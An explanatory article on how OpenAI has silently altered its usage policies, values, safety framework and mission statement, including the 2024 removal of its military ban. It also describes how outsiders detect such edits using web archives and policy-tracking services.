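# Silent edits to OpenAI's policies and web pages, and how outsiders detected them

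## What counts as a silent edit, and which OpenAI pages are at issue?

A silent edit is a change to published text that the publisher does not announce, or announces without saying what changed in substance. Since 2023, journalists, researchers and watchdog groups have found a series of places where OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, silently altered or removed text. The documents at issue are its rules for users, its mission statement, its framework for testing potentially dangerous models, its help pages and announcements, and the tax return of its nonprofit parent. Outsiders usually found the changes by comparing the live text with an older copy, often from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores web pages.

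Without the words "in substance", the term would cover almost every update to a website. For example, on 23 May 2026 ConductAtlas, a policy tracker that saves selected policy pages at intervals and reports the differences, logged one modified sentence in OpenAI's rules for users (*OpenAI Usage Policies*, 2026). That sentence was part of the menu for choosing a language. OpenAI did not list this change in the changelog, the dated list of revisions at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026), and no reader lost anything by the omission. A workable test is whether someone who relied on the old wording would now be mistaken about what the rules allow or what OpenAI has promised.

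Whether an edit counts as silent doesn't depend on its motive. A lawyer who wants to bury a concession and a web editor who is tidying a cluttered page can make exactly the same change, and comparing the old and new text won't show which motive was behind it.

### Three grades of silence

Silent edits differ in how much OpenAI disclosed at the time.

1. Undated and unannounced. In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced all six "Core values" on its careers page with five new ones, headed by "AGI focus", and Semafor discovered the change from an Internet Archive copy of 25 September. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)
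2. Dated, with the substance undescribed. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and noted in the changelog that they were now "clearer" and more "service-specific", without a word about the ban on "military and warfare" uses that had gone.
3. Announced, with some changes left off the list. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, its document on severe risks from AI models, together with a summary of what was new; a former employee then objected to a cut in required testing.

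Reporters and critics use the word "quietly" for all of these. Semafor wrote that OpenAI "quietly revised" its values. The Intercept used the word in its headline *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), although OpenAI had dated that rewrite on the page itself. In the 2025 case, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). He objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further after the main run. Since OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a dated public post, he can hardly have meant that the whole update was quiet, and his charge makes sense only as a complaint about what a reader of that post would miss.

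Some uses of "silent" are weaker still. In February 2026 news spread that OpenAI's latest tax return no longer had the word "safely" in its mission statement. The News International reported in *Why did OpenAI remove one crucial word from its mission statement?* that the company had "secretly revised" it. "Secretly" is wrong, because the return is a public document with a date and a signature, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes OpenAI's own explanation of the rephrasing, in connection with its restructuring. The change can still be called silent, because the form asks only for a brief description of the mission and OpenAI did not mark there what had changed since the year before.

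The grade determines what an outsider has to find. If OpenAI gives no date, the outsider needs stored copies from before and after the change, and can say only that the edit happened between them. If OpenAI dates the revision but doesn't describe it, one reliable copy of the old text is enough. If OpenAI publishes a list of changes, checking it takes the most work, because someone has to compare both texts in full and check every difference against the list, and most readers have little reason to do that once they have a summary.

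OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its usage policies contrasts with a silent edit because the company announced it in advance. On 21 October, OpenAI added a changelog entry that described the changes in three sentences and gave an effective date of 20 November, thirty days later. It also published a help page, *We’re updating our Usage Policies* (2026), which listed the changes and said that the previous version remained in force until then. Only a comparison with the older text could show whether that list is complete.

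### Which OpenAI stands behind the text

Some of the later cases depend on which OpenAI legal entity made a statement. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary, under its control, to raise money for research. On 28 October 2025 it reorganised, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The Foundation owns 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

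Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, argued in The Conversation that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. This confuses shares with votes, since the Foundation still appoints every member of the Group's board, as Ebrahim also notes. His stronger point is that all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the people meant to supervise the company were largely the people who ran it.

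### What each kind of document commits OpenAI to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, is a contract. OpenAI describes it as an agreement, and it requires users to follow the usage policies as well. Businesses agree to a separate contract. OpenAI keeps an older version of that one, *Business terms* (2023), online and labelled as archived, so outsiders can get the previous wording of some contracts directly from OpenAI.

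Most of the obligations in this contract fall on the customer. The usage policies set out what users may not do, and a user who breaks them can lose access. The current version also lets OpenAI exempt chosen partners from some of the rules. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. It promises at least 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that "materially adversely impact" the user. All other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them.

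That notice clause does not cover the cases that drew the most attention, in which OpenAI relaxed a prohibition. A looser rule is not an adverse change for customers, so the clause gives nobody a right to advance warning. The people with a reason to object to looser rules on weapons or surveillance are mostly not customers. They have no contract with OpenAI and learn about its rules only by reading the page.

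Safety frameworks are public commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which customers do not sign, sets out how the company will test for and guard against "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Adler criticised the 2025 revision but granted that publishing it "wasn't strictly required". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

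OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It overlaps in places with the better-known Preparedness Framework, but an edit to one doesn't necessarily change the other. A critic who finds a deletion therefore has to check which document it is in.

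The Charter and the mission statement set out OpenAI's purpose. The 2018 Charter gives the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and adds specific commitments, including one to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. For years it was hard to say what would follow if OpenAI ignored these statements, but the restructuring gave the mission more legal weight. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. It considers the most important to be the requirement that the new corporation's directors consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

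Under that rule, the wording of the mission becomes the standard for the decision. Ebrahim argues that since the mission no longer mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". One could reply that the mission still implies safety, because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would plainly not benefit all of humanity. Both may be right, since directors would still have an implied duty but could argue about its extent in a way they could not if the mission mentioned safety.

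The tax return is different because an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. US tax-exempt organisations file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year, and the public can read it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, declaring that to the best of his knowledge it was true, correct and complete. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that the mission line has legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its exemption. The declaration covers the accuracy of the description in the year of filing, but does not oblige the organisation to describe itself the same way the next year.

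The remaining pages are careers pages, company pages, launch posts and help pages, which are the easiest to change. A careers page lists the values the company wants applicants to think it holds. A launch post or help page is closer to a factual statement to customers. For example, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* compares two versions of the help page on shopping with ChatGPT. OpenAI used to assure shoppers there that product results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships", but has since removed that assurance. Shoppers may well have relied on it. Under OpenAI's terms of use, those terms and any service-specific terms are the entire agreement between the company and the user, so by OpenAI's account a help page is not part of the contract. Consumer law may treat a misleading statement differently.

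The texts that bind OpenAI least are also the ones it can change with the least formality, and how much attention an edit gets is a poor guide to its legal effect. The deletion of the military ban made headlines, although the document that contained it mainly restricts customers. A change to the liability cap would probably get little press coverage, even though it would affect every paying user's rights.

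### Why outsiders read the wording so closely

People outside OpenAI cannot watch it test a model, read most of its contracts or see which users it bans. The nonprofit's sworn tax return for 2024 reports one employee and total revenue of $691,271, from which readers can learn almost nothing about the business that sells ChatGPT. That leaves OpenAI's public text, which outsiders can use as a standard to measure the company against and, when it changes, as some indication of where the company may be heading.

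An edit to a policy is an imperfect sign that the company's conduct has changed. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its military ban, and after OpenAI rewrote the policy, the outlet called the real-world consequences "unclear". A company can delete a rule it never enforced without changing what it does, and it can also change what it does without editing the rule. Sometimes an edit only makes the text match what the company was already doing, in which case the old wording was misleading.

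Treating every edit as an offence could also discourage companies from publishing. OpenAI published much of the text at issue voluntarily, and a company can avoid being caught making changes by publishing nothing. Bogen welcomed developers sharing their thinking on risk, but in the same message worried about a trend in which risks "get deprioritized" in companies' own guidelines just as AI systems come closer to posing them. Both concerns are reasonable, but they support different answers to how hard critics should press a company over a missing sentence.

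The edits raise two questions. The first is whether OpenAI has been hiding retreats from its commitments, tidying its pages as any large company does, or doing some of each. The second is how far archived copies can answer that. An archived page can be good evidence that certain words were online on a certain day, but it is much weaker evidence of when they were removed, and it doesn't show why OpenAI removed them.

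## How do outsiders catch a change to a web page?

The old text is the hardest thing to find, because hardly anyone saves a company's careers page in case the wording changes. Most people who catch a change therefore use the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of stored web pages, which includes copies of pages that nobody had a particular reason to save.

### From stored copy to change window

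The copies come from a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds there. Each visit produces a capture, and *Compare two versions of a website*, an Internet Archive tutorial, shows how to list the captures of one address and compare two of them. Each capture's own web address includes the time of the visit, written as fourteen digits for the year, month, day, hour, minute and second. In the example from the developer guide *Wayback machine*, 20130919044612 stands for 04:46:12 on 19 September 2013. The time is in Coordinated Universal Time, so a page saved on a Monday evening in San Francisco can carry Tuesday's date.

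A page may have hundreds of captures, most of them identical. The Internet Archive's CDX server answers a query about a page with a list that has one line for each capture. *wayback Documentation*, the manual of a Python tool for reading these lists, shows the line for the first capture of NASA's home page. It contains the address, the time (31 December 1996, 23:58:47), a status code of 200 (NASA's server delivered the page normally) and a digest of 32 letters and digits. The digest is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the stored file. If two captures have the same digest, their content is the same, and an outsider needs to open only one.

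Security Force Monitor's *Not all snapshots are created equal* (2018) shows how much work it saves to skip repeated captures. The group, which researches armies and police forces, wanted the history of one page on the Mexican defence ministry's website and found 57 captures. It had the server leave out every capture that matched the one before it, which left 31. Only 12 of those were useful, because the ministry had changed its website and the crawler kept saving error messages. Captures with the same hash have the same content, but a different hash shows only that something in the file changed, which may be just a new link in the footer.

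The finder then looks for the sentence in question. If the oldest capture has it and the live page doesn't, the finder can open the middle capture to see which half contains the change, then repeat the process on that half. With 57 captures this takes about six steps, provided that the sentence disappeared once and stayed away. The search ends at two neighbouring captures, the last with the old wording and the first with the new. The publisher must have made the edit between them, in an interval called the change window. Its length depends on how often the crawler captured the page, but any other dated sighting, such as a reporter's own look at the live page, can shorten it.

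Once the finder has two captures, a diff program can align them and mark what was added and removed. The stored files contain menus and scripts as well as the text, so it helps to extract the text first. The Wayback Machine has a comparison feature called Changes, which began as a tool for monitoring US government websites. Its calendar shades captures from grey to blue by how much they differ, and it marks deletions in yellow and additions in blue. Paz and Gehrke, in *How EDGI's Website Monitoring Team Uses an Open Source Tool*, describe how their group developed the software in 2017 and the Internet Archive built it into the Wayback Machine in 2019. Before that, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wayback machine now shows when a page was updated and what changed*, people had to click through the captures one at a time.

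Journalists can also archive pages before they are edited. Craig Silverman of ProPublica, who interviewed the Wayback Machine's director for a guide to the service, explains how to archive pages in bulk so that a reporter has a full set of earlier copies. He also explains how to check when each element of a page was archived, since the dates can differ.

The last step is to ask the company. OpenAI presumably keeps a history of its own pages and could say exactly when it made an edit, who approved it and why. A reply can also correct a mistaken comparison before it is published. If OpenAI doesn't reply, whoever found the edit has to treat the reason for it as unknown.

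### The "core values" of 2023

The simplest method is to compare an archived copy of a page with the live one, as Semafor did with OpenAI's careers page in a report of 12 October 2023. The Internet Archive's capture of 25 September listed six values: Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative and Growth-oriented. The live page listed five: AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit. OpenAI made the change at some point in the 17 days between the capture and the report.

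None of the old headings in OpenAI's list of core values survived, so a diff marks the whole list as changed and shows little about how its meaning changed. Journalists chose for themselves which old and new values to pair. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023) paired Thoughtful with Scrappy in its headline. Business2Community matched Audacious, under which OpenAI had encouraged "bold bets", with AGI focus, and treated Thoughtful as dropped. One could as well pair Collaborative with Team spirit, which makes part of the old list look reworded rather than dropped.

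The text under the first new value is better evidence of a shift than the headings are. In it, OpenAI said it was committed to building "safe, beneficial AGI" and that anything that didn't help with that was "out of scope". OpenAI had already published the goal of building safe, beneficial AGI in 2018, but the careers page added an instruction to applicants and staff about priorities.

The Independent gave a wider window of 21 days, from 25 September to 16 October. The later date is probably when the page was archived with the new list or when the reporter visited it. Semafor had seen the new list on the live page four days before that, so the two accounts are consistent and the shorter window is the better estimate. The Independent also credited Business Insider with spotting the update first, although Semafor had labelled its own story a scoop.

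The third date looks like a copying error. Al-Sibai wrote in *The Ever-So-Ethical OpenAI Just Replaced Its “Core Values” With Completely Different Ones*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that the old values were still up "as recently as September 21", citing Semafor. Semafor and Business2Community's comparison both give 25 September. The error did little harm, because the old list was online on both days, but anyone who combined Al-Sibai's date with Semafor's would get a window for the edit that was four days too long. An error towards a later date could have excluded the day OpenAI made the edit.

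OpenAI did not immediately answer Semafor's request for comment. The Independent asked whether the new values signalled a change of direction, and Al-Sibai asked which of Altman's definitions of AGI the company meant. Altman had described AGI in February as smarter than humans and later as equal to a median co-worker. Neither article included a reply, so the reason for the edit stayed unknown. Al-Sibai suggested that either lists like these are "corporate blather" or the new one revealed a single-minded focus on AGI, and both readings remained possible.

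By September 2026 OpenAI had changed the five values too, and its careers page listed "Update quickly" and "Intense focus." Someone with only that copy and the 2023 articles could date the change only to a window of almost three years, and would have to check the captures in between to narrow it.

### Projects that watch policy pages

A journalist usually has to suspect a change before looking for it in the Wayback Machine, but policy trackers save and compare pages whether or not anyone expects an edit.

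Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* describes free software that anyone can run on a server to track a set of terms. For each document, a person writes a short file that gives the page's address and the part of the page that holds the terms. The software fetches the page several times a day, keeps only that part, and removes advertisements, internal links and details that change constantly, such as relative dates. It records a new version only if the remaining text has changed. It also keeps the raw snapshots, so if the wrong part of the page was selected, others can correct the selection and extract the text again. Each document's public history shows deleted words in red and added words in green.

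Different groups run the collections. The law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started the generative AI collection to study how such services responded to draft regulation, and volunteers later took it over. According to Open Terms Archive, it tracked 141 documents from 48 services, twice a day, from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025. It began just after the Internet Archive captured OpenAI's old values, but it tracked terms of service and similar documents, so it doesn't cover careers pages. It also has no record of edits made in 2026. Its server is in London and its scope is the European Union and China, so it may miss wording that OpenAI uses only in its American terms.

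Saving both versions of a page doesn't ensure that anyone notices what was removed. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a memo that a volunteer wrote for the project, summarises OpenAI's usage-policy rewrite of 10 January 2024. It describes the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples. It also lists new rules for people who build GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), even a ban on profanity in GPT names. It does not mention that OpenAI had removed the ban on military and warfare uses.

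The Midas Project, an American watchdog nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, runs Watchtower, a dashboard with a narrower subject that relies more on human judgement. Gallagher, writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, says that Watchtower tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Tracking violations means comparing a policy with the company's conduct, which a diff can't do. The group made such a comparison when it claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the claim, arguing that its own framework was ambiguous.

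The Midas Project also asks companies questions and checks their answers against later events. When Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model in February 2026, the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode had already been running on the new model.

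Watchtower covers safety policies, so it leaves out most of what a company publishes, such as liability caps and help pages on shopping. The Midas Project also campaigns against companies it considers careless, and it chooses which changes to analyze. The old and new wording it cites is evidence of a change, but its account of what the change means is best read as argument.

### ConductAtlas and its noise

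ConductAtlas, which sells alerts to subscribers, monitors policies far more widely and with far less human attention. According to its *How the archive is captured and verified*, ConductAtlas' software fetches policy documents from 343 platforms every day and computes a SHA-256 hash of each. If the hash matches the previous one, the software records that it checked. If the hash differs, the software compares the two versions sentence by sentence, which is supposed to screen out changes unrelated to policy. ConductAtlas stores each version's raw file, hash, capture time and, where one exists, a reference to a Wayback Machine copy. Outsiders can use these to check its record against an independent one.

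ConductAtlas also publishes an impact summary and a severity rating for each change. It says that Anthropic's Claude models produce its "AI analysis", including the ratings, and that they make errors. On its page about OpenAI, ConductAtlas (2026) labels the company description "Generated by a model from the captured document; not read by a person". The individual change records don't carry that label, but software almost certainly writes their summaries too.

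On 25 June 2026, ConductAtlas logged one modified sentence in OpenAI's usage policies because the names of the available languages had disappeared from the top of the page. On 29 June it logged another because the language menu had returned. The rules were the same throughout. The page's hash on 29 June doesn't match its hash on 23 May, the last version before the menu disappeared, so the page had not returned exactly to its earlier state. The hashes don't show how large the difference is.

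In the next record, on 26 July, ConductAtlas reported two modified sentences but also, in the summary, "identical text" before and after. The full diff (ConductAtlas, 2026) shows that someone at OpenAI, or its publishing software, had replaced four straight apostrophes in the changelog with curly ones. The hash and sentence count were correct, and so was the verdict that nothing of substance had changed, but the text was not identical. By ConductAtlas's own description, the diff step should have kept such changes from becoming new versions.

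A reader can also misjudge when a page changed, because ConductAtlas's public record shows when it first stored the old version rather than when it last saw that version. The record of 25 June dates the previous version to 23 May, so the change could seem to have happened at any time in those 33 days. If the daily checks ran as ConductAtlas describes, the software would have fetched the page on 24 June and found the old hash, which narrows the change to about one day.

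Noise can distort counts of policy changes. In a post of 12 June 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported 36 OpenAI "governance events", against 19 for Google's Gemini and 3 for Anthropic, and concluded that OpenAI changed its terms more often than any other AI provider. The post's timeline included two changes to language menus and one to the spacing around links. By October, ConductAtlas' page on OpenAI listed 10 changes in total, and its *Policy Drift Analysis* (2026), which leaves out low-severity entries, gave 6 since monitoring began in March. ConductAtlas evidently became stricter about what it counts. The June ranking is unreliable unless the other companies' pages produced noise at the same rate.

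The summaries can also disagree about a single revision. The June post presented the privacy-policy edit of 12 June as a serious loss of transparency, in which OpenAI had removed a disclosure about data from advertisers and added language on scanning users' contacts. The version history in ConductAtlas (2026) lists "No material change detected" for the same date, beside a count of added and removed sentences. The page on OpenAI describes the edit as a reorganisation that clarified advertising practices and rates it "Medium". Readers have to compare the two versions of the policy to find out what OpenAI changed.

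Severity ratings can fail to separate substantive edits from trivial ones. *OpenAI Safety Standards* (ConductAtlas, 2026) records that OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback from its safety standards page on 24 May 2026. ConductAtlas rated the change "Low" and "Neutral", the same ratings it gave a change to the language menu. The ratings may be fair, since the shorter page still covers expert evaluations and feedback from use, but a subscriber who filters out low-severity alerts would miss the edit.

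ConductAtlas has gaps in coverage too. It started saving the usage policies only on 11 May 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), so it can't show the edits of 2023 to 2025. Its 17 OpenAI documents don't include the Preparedness Framework, the Charter, the careers page or the help pages. It does list the Frontier Governance Framework, with 24 stored versions, but its software could not extract any readable text from the file. If OpenAI edited a commitment in that document, ConductAtlas would show only that the file's hash had changed. The 30 July change to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on that model, was the addition of three links to related articles, according to the diff from ConductAtlas (2026). Such links may explain why ConductAtlas holds 23 versions of that report and only 6 of the usage policies.

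### Screenshots, saved files and careful readers

Some changes come to light because a reader kept a copy. A screenshot can preserve a page that a crawler never visited or couldn't reach, such as one that appears only after a customer logs in. It is weaker evidence than a capture, which is a page stored by a third party that any reader can open and check, because the screenshot's date usually comes from the owner's device and anyone can alter an image. Matching screenshots from unrelated people are stronger evidence. Semafor and The Independent both used the word "screenshot" for the Internet Archive's copy of the careers page, which is a capture.

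A customer that saved the contract terms as a PDF on the day it signed has the exact wording it agreed to, whatever OpenAI's website shows later. If two customers saved the same file, matching hashes prove that neither has altered its copy. The hash doesn't show when OpenAI published the file, so the customer also needs a dated email or signed contract to establish that.

When a company publishes a document as a file, outsiders can compare versions without an archive if someone kept the old file. After OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post by someone who reads such documents closely, linked to the PDFs of both versions. According to the post, the new framework was "clearly better" in structure and gave more space to the risk that models inside the company might act against their developers' intentions, but it was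 too vague to amount to much of a commitment. Comparing the full versions revealed improvements that a search for one deleted phrase would have missed.

People who have already studied the old text closely can catch a change fastest. AIWI, an organisation that urges AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of experts and sent the company its findings. When OpenAI expanded the policy, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) could describe what had changed and which of the reported gaps OpenAI had closed. It called the new version the most comprehensive policy among the leading AI companies.

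## What happened to the ban on military use in January 2024?

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. It knew the old text because it had quoted the ban eight months earlier in *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023). That article was about the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps for the US military. An official there said he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things that a human analyst might miss. When The Intercept asked how OpenAI would enforce its ban in such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

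### The old and new wording

In the old version, OpenAI barred activity with "high risk of physical harm", such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It also barred "high risk government decision-making". In the new version, it told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI has since reworded the rules on weapons and national security again.

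| Version | Weapons | Military and national security |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" uses |
| From 10 January 2024 | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" | No mention of the military |
| From 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
| From 20 November 2026 | Same ban, but OpenAI may exempt partners from "certain restrictions" | Law enforcement uses need approval too |

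The January 2024 rewrite slightly widened the weapons rule, because the old example covered only developing weapons and the new one also covered using them. But the military ban that OpenAI deleted had already covered most uses of weapons, so the addition restored only part of what was removed.

How much the edit deleted depends on how one reads the old rule. The Intercept called it a "blanket ban", taking all military activity to be high-risk. But "military and warfare" was an example under a heading about physical harm, so the rule could also be read as covering only military activity that might hurt someone, which would have let an army clerk use ChatGPT to draft a leave form. The broad reading is more natural, because the ban named the military as well as warfare, and a rule aimed only at violence would hardly have needed both words.

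The exact words are therefore important, and some of the coverage got them wrong. Verdict, a technology news site, quoted the old ban as "military warfare", without the "and", which makes a ban on both military use and warfare read as a ban on warfare alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* used the same phrase in its summary, but included screenshots of the old and new policies, so readers could check the wording.

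### Was the deletion quiet?

The changelog entry for 10 January 2024, which calls the policies "clearer" and more "service-specific", was public within four days of the change. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, last updated on 14 January, quotes it. The entry's own date can't show when OpenAI wrote it, because a company can add a line to a changelog at any time.

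OpenAI seems to have published a second notice about the rewrite. The Independent and Verdict both quoted a "blog post" in which OpenAI said it had made the policies "more readable" and added service-specific guidance. In the same passage, The Independent called the alteration "unannounced", which is contradictory if "alteration" means the whole rewrite. Neither notice mentioned the military.

The word "quietly" is fair to the deletion but not to the rewrite as a whole. A reader who saw either notice would have known that the page had changed, but would have had no reason to think that OpenAI had removed an entire category of forbidden use. The Intercept's account became less precise over time. Its first report described the deletion as part of a "major rewrite" and gave OpenAI's stated reason. In *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (March 2026), it wrote that the company had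 "silently deleted this prohibition from its terms of service". The ban was in the usage policies, a separate document from the terms, and the later article did not mention the dated rewrite.

Bai's memo on this revision for Open Terms Archive records even a ban on GPTs for "fostering romantic companionship" but does not mention that OpenAI deleted the ban on military use. Bai wrote that the universal rules "integrated" the existing restrictions, which was true of weapons development but not of military and warfare. OpenAI had reorganised the whole document, which may have contributed to the oversight, because a diff would have marked much of the text as changed and the missing words would have been a small part of it.

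The Intercept had a reason to look for those words, while Bai was summarising a long document for a general collection of terms. OpenAI had told readers to expect the new material about GPTs.

### OpenAI's explanations, in order

OpenAI first explained the change as a matter of style. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because ordinary people around the world now used its tools and could build their own GPTs. He called the principle "Don't harm others" broad but easy to grasp, and pointed out that OpenAI had named weapons and injury to others as clear examples.

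The Intercept then asked whether the ban on harm covered all military use, and Felix declined to say. He replied that OpenAI banned any use of its technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property, or breach the security of a service or system. His reply left open whether a military could be a customer for anything else.

OpenAI addressed this in a later statement, which Engadget had by 14 January and The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. The company said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It said it had not been clear whether the old policy's ban on "military" use allowed such work, so the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have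 these discussions".

This reason is a business or political one, unlike the editorial aim of making the page easier to remember. Both could be true, and Felix may have answered the first email before anyone had agreed on a fuller statement. But if the update was meant to permit discussions with the Pentagon about working together, the changelog entry and Felix's first reply both left out one of its purposes.

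OpenAI's claim about clarity is only partly convincing. The old wording could catch harmless or protective work, such as security tools for open source software, but OpenAI could have solved that problem by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it removed the reference to the military, which made the policy less clear about whether it covered all military use. OpenAI's own spokesperson then would not say whether it did.

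The statement also suggests that OpenAI's conduct changed before its policy did. Four days after the rewrite, the company said it was "already working with DARPA", and that collaboration almost certainly began while the ban was in force. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also began a sales effort during the ban. According to an Intercept report that Progressive Hub republished, the materials for a Defense Department training seminar in October 2023 included a Microsoft presentation on how the Pentagon could use ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E for tasks from document analysis to machine maintenance. The presentation doesn't show that a sale took place, and Microsoft sells AI services under its own name. Still, even before the edit, the old page would have misled anyone who relied on it to learn where OpenAI's technology might end up.

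### How much did the new text still forbid?

Read literally, a rule against using weapons or injuring others would forbid helping to aim an air strike, a central part of warfare, but would allow translation, logistics, training, software maintenance and most office work. The Intercept noted that, judging by a review of custom GPTs, US military personnel already seemed to be using them to speed up paperwork.

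Lucy Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, saw the danger in the work between those two groups. She told The Intercept that the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting platform and claim to have nothing to do with weapons, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. A model that sorts satellite images for an intelligence unit does not itself injure anyone, but the unit may pass its findings to people who choose targets.

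Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, said the new policy seemed to put legality ahead of safety. Developing weapons and waging war can be lawful, so a rule that stresses "flexibility and compliance with the law" restrains a military less than one that bans military use by name. She cited a 2022 paper in which she and OpenAI researchers had flagged the risks of military use. She also predicted that using language models in war would lead to "imprecise and biased operations" and more civilian casualties, because the models are inaccurate and biased.

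Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the timing, given the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza. She also found the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. In 2023, she had already taken OpenAI's silence about the old ban as proof of "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

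The deletion probably mattered most for enforcement. OpenAI has to know who the customer is to enforce a ban on military use, but to enforce a ban on harm it has to know what the customer does with the answers, which armed forces rarely tell suppliers. The old rule was crude and would have blocked some good work, but OpenAI could have checked compliance far more easily. However, OpenAI had given no sign in 2023 that it was enforcing the old rule, so it may have given up little in practice.

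### From a ban to a requirement for approval

For a while after the rewrite, OpenAI described its limits much as Felix had. When the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". It also described a new formal process in which its product policy and national security teams judged each proposed partnership. It had mild uses in mind, such as translation, logistics and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

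The defence contracts came the next year. On 2 June 2025 Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's federal partnerships, said she was working on four projects, and The Washington Times (2025) listed the Defense Department and the intelligence community among the partners. OpenAI then accepted a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal, Then Calms Fears About Weaponized AI* dates the contract to 17 June and reports that the department would explore using AI in administration and security.

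The Intercept later sued for the contract papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request US government records, and published what it learned in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). According to that report, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop prototypes for the armed forces, for uses that included logistics, intelligence decisions and general "warfighting". The Intercept says OpenAI's contract was for two years, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) says one. The Intercept's figure is probably more reliable because it has the papers.

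OpenAI changed its usage policies again that autumn. The software company Databricks keeps a copy, printed on 3 October 2025, in its online documentation. The policies bar "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. The January 2024 wording did not include "procurement". Adding it partly addresses a concern from that time, when The Intercept named processing procurement orders as one way a chatbot could help a military. The policies also bar use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval" and forbid automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

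The approval rule is weaker than the old ban, because OpenAI can grant permission, but stricter than the January 2024 text on non-violent uses. An army office that wanted ChatGPT for its paperwork could have gone ahead under the 2024 policy, but may need OpenAI's consent under the 2025 policy. The rule lets OpenAI choose its national security customers without requiring it to disclose who they are.

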